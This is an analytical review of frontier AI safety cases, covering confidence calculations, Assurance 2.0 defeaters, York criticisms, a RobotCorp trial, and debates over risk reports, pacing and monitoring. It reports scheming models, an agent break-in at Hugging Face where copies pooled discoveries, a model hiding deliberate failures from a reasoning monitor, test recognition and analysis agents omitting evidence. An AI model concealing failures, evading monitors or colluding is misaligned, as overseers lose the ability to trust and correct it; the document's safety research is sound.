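A claim that sets a limit on risk is the most useful kind for a decision-maker, who can weigh that risk against the benefits. It is also the hardest to support, because tests alone can't show that a disaster is rare enough. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without a critical failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without one is only about 50%. Showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. They also explain how aviation gets round this problem.

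Aircraft engineers also have evidence about how a team designed and checked the software, which might make them 95% confident that it contains no critical faults. In that case, *n* hours without a failure support a prediction about the next 10*n* hours. Regulators can also approve the first few aircraft for the first few months, then use that experience to justify the next step, so they don't need assurance for the whole life of the fleet on the first day. With both the prior evidence and staged approval, about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough.

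Frontier developers can copy the gradual release, though they often replace a model before it has built up much of a record. But they can't match the initial 95%, because it comes from what Bloomfield and Rushby call "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network.

A limit on risk also needs a definition of harm. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars, a threshold that Clymer and colleagues use for catastrophe. The usual method of multiplying probability by severity fails for human extinction, because any probability above zero seems to give an infinite risk. A developer could avoid calculating the risk by using a test from British safety regulation and arguing that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further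 would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. On its own, though, this test could allow a very dangerous system if nobody knew how to make it safer.

A developer can make a comparative claim, such as that a new model is no less safe than the one it replaces. The evidence would be the old model's safety record, results from the same tests on both models, and a reason to think the new model adds no new kind of harm. Even a test that misses half of all failures can show which model fails more often, provided it misses the same share in both. But if testers can't detect a 10% increase in risk, ten successive releases that each raise risk by 10% could all pass, leaving it 2.6 times as high. The old model also provides no baseline for abilities that only the new model has.

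A claim about a capability proxy, such as that the model scores below an apprentice on hacking exercises, is the easiest to test. The developer still needs evidence connecting the score to harm, including evidence of who would misuse the model, how often they would try and how much damage they could do.

A comparison is probably good enough for a minor update to a model with a good record. A model with new dangerous abilities needs a limit on risk, but developers have the least evidence for such a limit when the abilities are new.

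### Why confidence needs a separate number

A developer can claim that a risk is very low and still be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. A developer can choose between a strong claim with less support, such as "no cyber risk", and a weaker claim with more support, such as a stated limit on the chance of losses above a certain amount.

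Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines the two:

*R* = *P* × *R*₁ + (1 − *P*) × *R*₂

Here *P* is the probability that the argument is correct, *R*₁ is the risk if it is, and *R*₂ is the risk if it isn't. Buhl, Sett and colleagues' sketch sets a yearly limit of 10⁻⁷. If the argument has a 95% chance of being correct, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were wrong, the overall risk is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 500 times that limit. Even if a correct argument meant no risk, the developer would need 99.99% confidence in it to stay within the limit.

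### How doubt accumulates

Suppose an argument has ten premises that must all be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, confidence that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If reviewers don't know how the premises are related, they can only be sure that it is at least 50%. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, so their 5% chances of being false add up to 50%. In the best case, all ten are true or false together, and confidence stays at 95%.

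The 2025 study applied both calculations to a small part of a cyber misuse argument, the claim that a developer would take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This part has seven components, and reviewers would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the claim. A case with 100 such components would need about 99.95% for each. Adding doubts gives a lower limit on confidence that holds however the premises are related, which is the main reason to use this method. The study wrongly describes it as assuming independence.

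Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both calculations, no longer recommend them for general use. The calculated confidence falls with every premise a developer adds, so a thorough argument scores worse than a careless one. They still think multiplying is right for the study's example, in which staff must detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the model down, each on time. For other arguments, they now choose the rule based on how the sub-claims support the main claim. The table applies the old and new rules to two sub-claims held with 95% and 90% confidence.

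| How the sub-claims relate | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Both must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 85.5% |
| Both must be true, and nobody knows how they are related | Add the doubts | At least 85% |
| They are independent grounds for the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.5% |
| They are overlapping grounds for the same conclusion | Take the higher confidence | At least 95% |
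| Each covers half of the risk | Take the average | 92.5% |

The same two inputs give results from 85% to 99.5% depending on the rule used to combine them, so a developer who wants a high number could get one by describing the argument differently. Each rule therefore needs a side-claim that the rule suits the argument, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in that side-claim.

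This can lower the calculated confidence when a developer adds evidence. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but with only 90% confidence that the two methods are independent enough, the final figure is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Confidence shouldn't have fallen, because the developer would still have the testing even if the methods weren't independent.

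Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, had found worse problems in a dozen earlier numerical methods. In one method, cutting confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their new method avoids this, because reviewers would reject such an argument before calculating anything. But avoiding absurd answers is a minimum requirement, and doesn't show that claims rated at 90% are true nine times in ten.

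These rules also need starting numbers, which usually come from expert judgement. To make that judgement more repeatable, the 2025 study used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy estimated a probability, then estimated it again after seeing a summary of the group's answers, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities matched outcomes better than those of the site's human forecasters.

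The panel then gave a 67% probability to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and only 19% to the objection that models scheme to get round further training. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but 50 copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Unlike the forecasting questions, the objections to the safety case also had no known outcomes.

### Searching for doubts instead

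Many safety engineers distrust these numbers. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. The methods they used most were review by colleagues, searching for defeaters, and checklists. According to the 2025 study, 13 of them viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical.

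In Assurance 2.0, the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, comes before any calculation of confidence. Reviewers may dispute a claim directly, question the quality of the evidence, or accept the evidence but deny that the claim follows from it. Until someone resolves or accepts the doubt, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

The 2025 study compares the process to a trial. The developer's team argues for safety as strongly as it can, and challengers inside and outside the company argue against it, so the two sides' biases partly cancel out. In one review of a missile defence system, outsiders found a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant said they found it partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

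Finding and resolving specific doubts about an argument suits frontier AI better than calculating confidence numerically, because a specific doubt gives the developer something to fix. But the search has no objective stopping point, because the fallible people who look for doubts also judge when no credible ones remain. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives human confirmation bias as a reason to look for these doubts, which it calls defeaters. Counting resolved doubts doesn't help much either, because a developer that has resolved 18 out of 20 may have missed the one that matters. Safety researchers also disagree on whether resolving a doubt should raise confidence or just restore it to its earlier level.

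Reviewers are supposed to assess the risk left by each remaining doubt, but the 2025 study found no method in Assurance 2.0 for doing so. For example, if the doubt is whether staff would notice an unfamiliar kind of attack, nobody can say how likely that attack is or how much damage it would do.

The two approaches can still work together. A developer could estimate which unresolved doubts would lower confidence most and investigate those first. Rough numbers are enough for that, even if nobody should rely on the final percentage to approve a release.

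### The York criticism

Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, doubt that AI researchers are using safety cases in the proper sense. They start with the argument AI researchers usually give for adopting safety cases, which is that other dangerous industries have used them successfully and have techniques that would also work for frontier AI, so AI developers should write them too.

The first premise is historically true, but "successfully" is harder to establish because Buhl, Sett and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work. For the second premise, the York group suggests several techniques that could carry over. Developers could keep a log of hazards, set industry standards for how much each risk must fall, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk. The group concedes that mathematical proofs of correctness and many numerical methods probably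 won't work well for neural networks.

The second premise supports the conclusion only if AI researchers adopt the techniques, and the York group argues that they mostly haven't. Safety engineers start building a case when design begins and update it until the system is retired. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, focus on the decision to deploy. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues do discuss development, but they propose a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which the York group thinks would hide how decisions at one stage affect the next. The group also objects to the same paper's suggestion that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. A powerful system that nobody fully understands probably depends more on a careful organisation.

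This shows that aviation's record provides little support for an argument based only on tests at release, but not that such an argument is worthless. Practice has also moved toward York's position since the paper came out; OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines require safety documentation before a training run continues.

One of the York complaints is that the cyber inability template supports its claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence, without arguing why the claim follows. The 2025 study's attempt to fill in the missing argument shows why this matters. In its version, the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack, and no past attack of a new type caused more than $1 billion of damage in its first seven days. Written out, the argument has obvious weak points, since executives might ignore the emergency procedure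 and past attacks by people may be a poor guide to attacks with AI. It also supports only a limit on damage, which is a much weaker claim than "no risk".

The York group's own case study starts from the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two hazardous events, one in which the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and one in which it only appears to share its developer's aims. For each event, the argument describes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

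The paper also examines the remaining weapons risk. This risk comes partly from the training data, which is too large for developers to remove every relevant text. They therefore train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests. Because this training is imperfect, they also train the model to reason from written safety rules. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as more flattery of users.

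This is a clearer record of decisions than a set of test scores, but it doesn't show how much risk each step removes. The evidence also comes from published research rather than from one real system. As an example of risk reduction, the York group cites OpenAI and Apollo Research's anti-scheming experiment. The experiment's results may partly reflect the model's ability to recognise tests, and extending the argument to cover the system's whole life doesn't solve that problem.

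The best objection to the York group's methods is that they assume knowledge of how systems fail. An engine designer knows what a bird strike does to a fan blade and can test for it. AI developers often can't predict which behaviour a training decision will produce, so their hazard log will have gaps however diligent they are. The 2025 study encounters this problem with new kinds of attack and suggests putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit the damage from something unforeseen.

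The reply explains why a hazard log for frontier AI will be incomplete, but it doesn't excuse a developer for not keeping one. A developer needs no new science to record which training decisions staff made, which dangers they considered and who accepted the remaining risks. These records would also help investigators find the cause when something goes wrong.

### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

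Engineers used to learn a great deal about their system by writing a good safety case, so the document was evidence that somebody understood it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that this no longer holds when AI tools can quickly produce fluent, consistent arguments. People tend to think they understand a complicated thing until they have to explain it step by step, so a reviewer could think they understand a case because it is well written. Some of the evidence comes from programming, where people using AI can build software faster than they learn how to fix it. Bloomfield acknowledges that safety work may differ.

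The problem is worse if the model under review helps to write its own case. It could hide a weakness in a complex argument or tailor the text to win approval, and a reviewer who checks only for consistency might miss both.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose testing the decision-maker as well as the safety case. The decision-maker has to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. They should be able to explain each of these in their own words, reason from it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. Tests could include defending the case without help from AI and responding to a plausible AI-written passage that contains a logical flaw.

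Nobody can master every detail, so decision-makers may rely on other people if they say whom they trust and why. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn more, justify relying on someone else, or decline to decide. In a large company, the chief executive might trust a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone would show that such trust is justified.

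### Two trials of the method

The main trial concerned RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write robot software. Four people played the experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks, with help from a research leader and the inventor of the method.

The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's published scheming case, as a carmaker might rely on a supplier's safety case for a brake sensor. The case didn't fit because a customer doesn't get Google's oversight with the model. Doubts about the case also remained unresolved, and its reviewers had set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

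The team responded by limiting the agent to product development and adding controls to catch harmful code. It also widened the system under review to include the whole software development process and the places where the robots work. Finally, it changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. Comparing the argument with British guidance on insider threats revealed dangers that the team had missed, such as the AI influencing employees or helping a malicious one.

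Barrett and colleagues conclude that examining the team's understanding led to the engineering changes. The changes were sensible, but the trial had no comparison group, and any careful 12-week review might have produced the same ones. The personal statements provide more specific support, because writing them made team members admit gaps in their understanding of an argument they had helped to build.

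The second trial, which was only a sketch, applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares about superhuman AI. The team found that the same framework could organise the argument and identify its less justified parts, but that the argument had to rely more on theory and indirect evidence because superhuman AI doesn't exist yet and can't be measured.

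The trials did not test the central idea. The team wrote tests of understanding for the RobotCorp decision, but nobody took them. The new controls had been designed but not implemented, so there was no evidence to weigh, and the team didn't calculate confidence or remaining risk. The top-level claim included a target of one in 10,000 that the team had not derived from anything.

RobotCorp's difficulty with the DeepMind case would affect any business that builds a frontier model into a product with safety risks. Barrett and colleagues say AI developers don't currently give customers component safety cases, which cover only the model and give customers a base for their own safety cases. They recommend that developers state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, describe known ways the model can fail, and link test results to an exact version and set-up. Suppliers of railway and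 car components already provide similar documents.

A component case based on the model's inability to cause harm would suit customers well, but it will probably stop being possible for the most capable models. One based on the model's good intentions would also work, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Until such cases exist, each customer has to design its own controls and prove that they work. Developers could publish the conditions of use and the known failures now, before they have a complete argument.

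### What a validated method would look like

Reviewers using a sound method should mostly agree with each other. Researchers could measure this by giving the same safety case to several teams who don't confer, then comparing their verdicts and the doubts each team considers decisive.

Researchers should also test whether reviewers can find planted flaws. They could insert known errors into some arguments, leave others intact, and record both misses and false alarms. If people wrote some of the arguments and AI wrote others, the same trial would show whether fluent writing makes mistakes harder to spot. Some reviewers could first take Barrett and colleagues' tests of understanding, to see whether they catch more errors than reviewers who don't.

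Finally, confidence should match outcomes. Of 100 claims held at 95% confidence, about five should turn out false, and 15 false claims would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Researchers would have to use claims that can later be checked, such as whether staff will respond to every serious alert within half an hour. Testing very high confidence takes far more data. To support the 99.3% confidence required for each component of the small cyber argument, researchers would have to see about 430 such claims in a row come true. They can't check claims about catastrophes this way, only the smaller claims that support them.

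There has been little testing of this kind. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Graydon and Holloway found that people who propose numerical methods usually illustrate them with examples rather than testing them in controlled experiments or against historical records. One of the tasks Diemert and colleagues list for future research is to confirm that methods are trustworthy.

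The frontier AI work described here doesn't fill the gap. The 2025 study checked its panel against real outcomes, but only on general forecasting questions. The RobotCorp trial had a single team, so it couldn't measure agreement, and nobody attempted the exercise with the flawed AI-written passage. A first test of agreement would take fairly little work. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, so three more teams could review it separately for about one person-year of work in total.

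## Which gap matters most

Researchers broadly agree that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a very capable model, but they disagree about what to work on first. By late 2026, different researchers were prioritizing basic science, a science of risk assessment, honest estimates of risk, better monitoring, and practice at drafting safety cases. Some of them only seem to disagree, because they have different models or decisions in mind.

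### Basic science

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, asks whether people should approach AI safety as engineers, using methods that have worked for decades, or as scientists who first have to find out how intelligence works. Long is a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, so these doubts about engineering come from someone who is learning it. The argument has three premises:

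1. Safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system, stating its operating conditions and defining harm.
2. For a highly capable AI system, these steps immediately raise unsolved scientific questions.
3. The same questions are the subject of agent foundations, a branch of theory about what agents are and how they pursue goals.

Long concludes that it isn't clear how to use safety engineering on such systems, or whether it works.

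The boundary usually separates what the developer controls from everything else. If it is too small, the developer overlooks risks it is responsible for, and if it is too large, the developer has to answer for things it can't control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard the choice can be. In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, Autio (2026) asks whether "the agent" in that incident was the trained network, one running copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group of copies that pooled their discoveries through an internal package manager (a service that supplies software). Each answer suggests a different repair, such as retraining the network or cutting off communication within the group.

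Operating conditions are also difficult to define. Engineers might approve a self-driving car only for dry roads in daylight, and the car can't change the weather. But an AI agent that can write programs and find passwords can change its own operating conditions. Engineers also usually focus on harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attacks, but if a model is scheming, the attacker is part of the system.

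The best objection is that developers can draw a useful boundary without a theory of agency. Clymer and colleagues suggest dividing the system into subsystems, such as an agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then looks for ways that several could do so together. Autio also prefers to ask a practical question, whether the boundary of the model is the one that matters for testing and fixing it. Engineers could investigate that by cutting a channel between agents and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

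However, this method works only if someone lists the interactions. The eleven components that DeepMind's reviewers drew can form 2,036 groups of two or more, including 55 pairs, and an agent that writes software can add new components. OpenAI had assumed that agents on separate tasks couldn't communicate, so its list would probably have left out the interaction that mattered most.

Long's argument is therefore strong for systems that can alter their surroundings, and much weaker for a coding agent with a few fixed tools. Even for the more capable systems, some of the work is ordinary security. Stopping agents from leaving messages in a package manager, for example, did not require a theory of agency.

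### A science of risk assessment

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against using safety cases to decide when a company must pause AI development. Under this plan, a company that wants to deploy a model must convince outside auditors that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns.

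Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to judge complicated arguments without agreed principles, while companies pressed them to let work continue. Westover expects that auditors would approve dangerous models and that companies would carry on as before, with the auditors' approval. Lawmakers would also struggle to write a standard, and auditors could favor some companies over others.

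But if nobody can make a compelling case, a strict auditor would reject every dangerous model, and the plan would amount to a pause, which is close to what Westover wants. Buhl, Sett and colleagues accept that consequence when they say a developer without an adequate case should not deploy. Westover replies that auditors wouldn't stay strict under pressure. The Nimrod inquiry supports this, since officials signed off that aircraft's safety case with many risks still open, even though their field had far more experience with safety cases than AI has. The inquiry also suggests that a better science of risk wouldn't be enough by itself.

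Westover's own ideal, a competent team that continually decides how much AI research should go ahead, is open to a similar objection, because the team's judgements might be no more principled than the auditors'. Westover concedes that nobody could agree on such a team or legislate for it, and proposes cruder rules for now. One would stop companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Another would cap the computing power they use for AI research, perhaps at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. An inspector could enforce either rule without deciding whether a particular model is safe, though someone would still have to choose the numbers.

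Westover wants these limits immediately, so the slowdown would start while the science of risk assessment is still developing. But that science has to come before anyone relies on safety cases to approve models.

Some of the other objections would remain even with perfect science. Westover imagines a magic box that can tell whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. A company that relied only on the box to decide when to stop could still have a nearly dangerous model, or the method for making it, stolen. It might avoid tests in which the model could misbehave, leaving people less aware of what the newest models can do. Rivals would also find a promise to stop later less convincing than a pause today. These are reasons to doubt the policy, but they don't help much in deciding which research to fund.

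### Honest estimates of risk

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would rather have companies publish risk reports than safety cases. Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases for dangerous models, and thinks that trying to write one commits researchers to arguing that the model is safe. Because experts disagree so much about the dangers, Greenblatt also thinks collecting evidence is more useful than building a case for one side.

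A risk report can be good even if it concludes that a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but a safety case with that conclusion has failed, so its writers have a reason to keep working until the number looks better. They can mislead themselves without being dishonest. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team finds a flaw in the test after each failure and runs it again, up to three attempts in total, the model has about a 66% chance of passing. Greenblatt also worries about tests that would count in a model's favour if they went well but wouldn't change anyone's plans if they went badly.

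Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already brings together evidence of risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt has rediscovered an old debate among safety engineers, and that the complaint fits the AI researchers' version of the method better than the original. Their reply is convincing about what the document should contain but less so about the people who write it, because a team can keep a thorough list of hazards and still be too ready to believe it has dealt with them.

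One remedy is to have someone argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommended that reviewers read such arguments, called risk cases, alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That history is weak evidence about what would happen if reviewers read both. OpenAI's requirement for a written dissent is a small version of the idea, and its results would be better evidence.

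The weakness of Greenblatt's approach is that a risk report doesn't oblige anyone to act. A company could publish the 5% estimate and release the model anyway. Greenblatt recommends risk analysis partly because development would probably go ahead even if nobody could make a safety case, and outsiders could at least learn from a frank estimate how much risk the company has accepted.

### Monitoring

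On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. According to the news analysis *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model.

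There is a good argument for starting with monitoring. Tests before release become less trustworthy as models learn to recognise them, whereas monitoring covers the model's real work. A developer that can no longer monitor its models also loses evidence for most other parts of a safety case, including the claim that a model did not deliberately underperform in a test.

Competition is a reason for companies to share the check. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground, while under common rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reports that after details of design changes leaked, Pachocki moved quickly to correct misunderstandings that might have started a race to the bottom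 on monitorability. If rivals believed that a hard-to-monitor design explained the success of OpenAI's Astra model, they might copy that design.

Astra is also the main reason to doubt that a safety case can rely heavily on monitoring, because when instructed to, it can hide most of its deliberate failures from a monitor that reads its reasoning. People can't easily catch what the monitor misses by reading the records themselves. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had 1.2 million cache entries and roughly 1,300 very long transcripts to review. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the AI agents helping with the analysis repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident. Some of the major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. How well people can monitor a model therefore depends on other models and on the quality of the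 logs.

No model can fail the check yet, because OpenAI hasn't specified a pass mark or set the first capability threshold. Supporters therefore can't yet defend the check on the grounds that a model like Astra might fail it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) considers the proposal a fancy way of having no limits. That may be premature, since developers could still agree on the missing numbers.

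OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers can measure perplexity easily, but further training or better tools can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of text. OpenAI would also use other tests, and it would have to rely mainly on those to assess dangerous abilities.

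Work that starts with monitoring can extend to other protections. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had described monitoring as one layer of protection, along with alignment, isolated test environments and safeguards that block harmful outputs.

### Learning by drafting

The AI Security Institute's researchers use sketches such as *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* to choose what to study. Pfau describes judging proposed solutions by mathematical proof and experiment, so theorists and experimenters can work on the same case.

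Joshua Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. In Clymer's example, a copy of a future model might, in rare cases, become hostile to people, then share the argument that persuaded it with the other copies until all of them were hostile. If this starts in one conversation in a million, a developer who tests 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but it is about 95% likely to happen at least once in three million real conversations. As a defence, Clymer suggests using a variety of models that are unlikely to share the same fault, and says the idea came from thinking about what a comprehensive safety case would need.

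Greenblatt's worry about motivated reasoning applies less to sketches. A sketch isn't used to approve anything, so its author has little to gain by hiding a gap. The more serious problem is that sketching produces a long list of gaps without ranking them by importance. The debate sketch alone has several, and a developer who closed all but one might still have no usable argument.

Clymer thinks that someone choosing a job would be more useful doing ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company than working on safety cases. Clymer also prefers to base near-term policy on risk reports, partly because they take less work and would meet less political resistance.

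### What divides them

Clymer and Greenblatt therefore agree about what companies should publish now, even though Clymer helped to popularise safety cases and Greenblatt criticises them. Westover and the AI Security Institute also disagree less than they seem to. Westover objects to approving models based on safety cases, but the institute's sketches aren't meant to justify approval, and both want better ways to assess risk. OpenAI doesn't think it has the answer, and doubts that safety cases for AI can easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

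Three disagreements remain. Clymer and colleagues' method assumes that engineers can get far with very capable systems before someone answers the theoretical questions, an assumption Long doubts. Greenblatt thinks arguing for safety makes researchers less accurate, but Clymer thinks writing the argument out makes them more accurate. Westover expects auditors to give in to pressure, while anyone who wants to make safety cases a condition of release has to believe they won't.

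How much each gap matters depends on the decision. Suppose a company wants to sell a model as a coding agent, and the model scores just above the company's threshold for dangerous hacking.

The score alone doesn't determine what the company should study first. If the model is good at hacking but monitors easily catch it misbehaving, the main danger is criminal customers. The company should then pay a red team to attack its safeguards and measure how quickly staff respond. Clymer has argued that developers could already give high assurance against some misuse. As evidence, Clymer cites Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, which withstood thousands of hours of attacks by fairly skilled contractors. If Clymer is right, Westover's "even in theory" is too strong for this kind of danger.

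Now suppose the model has the same hacking score but is much better than its monitors at concealing what it does. The red team's failure to break the safeguards would no longer be strong evidence that they work, because the model might succeed where the red team failed. The company would need evidence about the model's aims, and Westover's claim is much more plausible in this case. Long's questions matter too if the company plans to run thousands of copies that can communicate.

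The required level of confidence changes the priority just as much. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, and that its safeguards would prevent a disaster 99% of the time if it were. Ignoring other dangers, the risk is 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%. If the board will accept 1%, the most useful work is to check whether the safeguards are that good. Under Buhl, Sett and colleagues' limit of one in ten million, the safeguards could fail against a scheming model only once in two million times. By the earlier formula, showing this would take about six million trials without a failure. The company would do better to look for evidence in the model's training or internal computations that scheming is far less likely than 20%.

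Greenblatt makes a related point about the other 80%. It may be fairly easy to reach an 80% chance that a model is safe, but much harder to gather the evidence a company would need to recognise a safe model. Without that evidence, the company can be only 80% confident in any model, even a safe one.

Whether Clymer's optimism is justified also depends on how safe the system has to be. Clymer thinks developers could become more than 90% confident in the safety of a superintelligent system by having a trusted AI system help to build and check a slightly more capable one, which then does the same for the next, and so on. If each of ten handovers had a 99% chance of going well, independently of the others, the whole chain would have about a 90% chance. A 90% chance might satisfy someone who thinks the alternative is worse, but it is far below the standard for aircraft, and Clymer doesn't claim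 to meet that standard.

Finally, how the board uses the case matters. Suppose the company puts the yearly risk at 0.9%, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 3%. If the board uses the case only for information, the reasons for that range are the most useful part. The board might learn that most of the uncertainty is about whether staff will answer alerts at night, and hire more staff before release. Greenblatt's kind of report would work well for this purpose.

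If any estimate below 1% automatically permits the release, the same uncertainty becomes a serious problem, because the evidence can't show whether the true figure is above or below 1% and the company gains from every assumption that lowers the estimate from 1.1% to 0.9%. Westover's objections then apply in full, and the priority is an agreed method for making the estimate and reviewers who can refuse the release.

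### Findings that should change minds

Greenblatt's disagreement with the York group would be the cheapest to investigate. Researchers could give many teams the same model with a hidden fault, ask half for a safety case and half for a risk estimate, and count how many in each half found the fault. Some of the safety case teams should use the York methods, with a hazard log from the start of development. If those teams did as well as the estimators, Greenblatt would have less reason to prefer risk reports. If they missed the fault more often, the York group's reply would describe an ideal that people don't meet in practice.

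Long's view would be less plausible if several teams independently mapped the same network of capable agents and attackers then found almost no routes to harm that were missing from the maps. It would be more plausible if each new generation of models found routes that no team had mapped, even after engineers had learned from the previous ones.

If an auditor rejected a commercially important model and the decision was not overturned, Westover would have to address that evidence. One refusal wouldn't prove that auditors would always resist pressure, but repeated approvals of safety cases with known serious faults would be strong evidence that they don't. Westover's theoretical claim would be seriously weakened if a developer produced a safety case for a model able to evade its safeguards, and hostile reviewers with full access couldn't find a decisive flaw.

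For monitoring, the main question is whether developers can make a model more capable than Astra while restoring the effectiveness its monitors have lost. If they can, a shared check would be easy to pass and hard to argue against. If monitors keep getting worse at every company, a strict check would stop most frontier development, and companies would have a strong motive to set the pass mark low.

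Supporters of drafting safety case sketches could check how many of the open problems they found this way have since been solved, and whether any solution changed what a developer did. If other researchers had already listed most of the solved problems before anyone drafted a sketch, drafting deserves less credit.

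## How long closing the gaps might take

How long closing the gaps takes depends on how good the safety case has to be. Developers can already write a rudimentary one, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues noted in 2024. A case that hostile reviewers with full access can't refute is much harder, and one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is harder still. A time estimate for one of these standards is therefore of little use for the others.

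Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 shows how far the rudimentary stage has progressed. Its section on misalignment is more than 60 pages long and lists its own limitations, including that models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Some of the claims are no stronger than "somewhat unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated", far weaker than aviation's one in a billion per flight hour.

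### The few published estimates

Hardly anyone has estimated when the harder stages might be finished. Neither the AI Security Institute nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a date, and nobody seems to have estimated when a frontier AI safety case might match one in aviation. The available figures come mostly from four people and one company's list of goals.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made two forecasts about interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Ryan Greenblatt argued the same year that companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if very capable AI arrives soon. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert views, includes two estimates from Joshua Clymer. The most recent estimate is from Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*,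 a response to a newer essay by Amodei. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records Anthropic's past safety goals and their target dates.

| Who and when | What the forecast covers | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | Interpretability that reliably detects most problems in a model | Anthropic's goal for 2027 | Not reached so far |
| Amodei, 2025 | An "MRI for AI" that works even on very advanced models | Within 5–10 years | Too early to judge |
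| Greenblatt, 2025 | A high-assurance safety case, if a company builds AI better than top human experts within four years | Less than 20% likely | Too early to judge |
| Clymer, 2025 or later | High assurance against extinction-level threats from dramatically superhuman AI | Not for at least five years | Too early to judge |
| Clymer, 2025 or later | More than 90% confidence that a superintelligent system is safe | Possible, perhaps even 95% with a couple of years of careful research | Untested |
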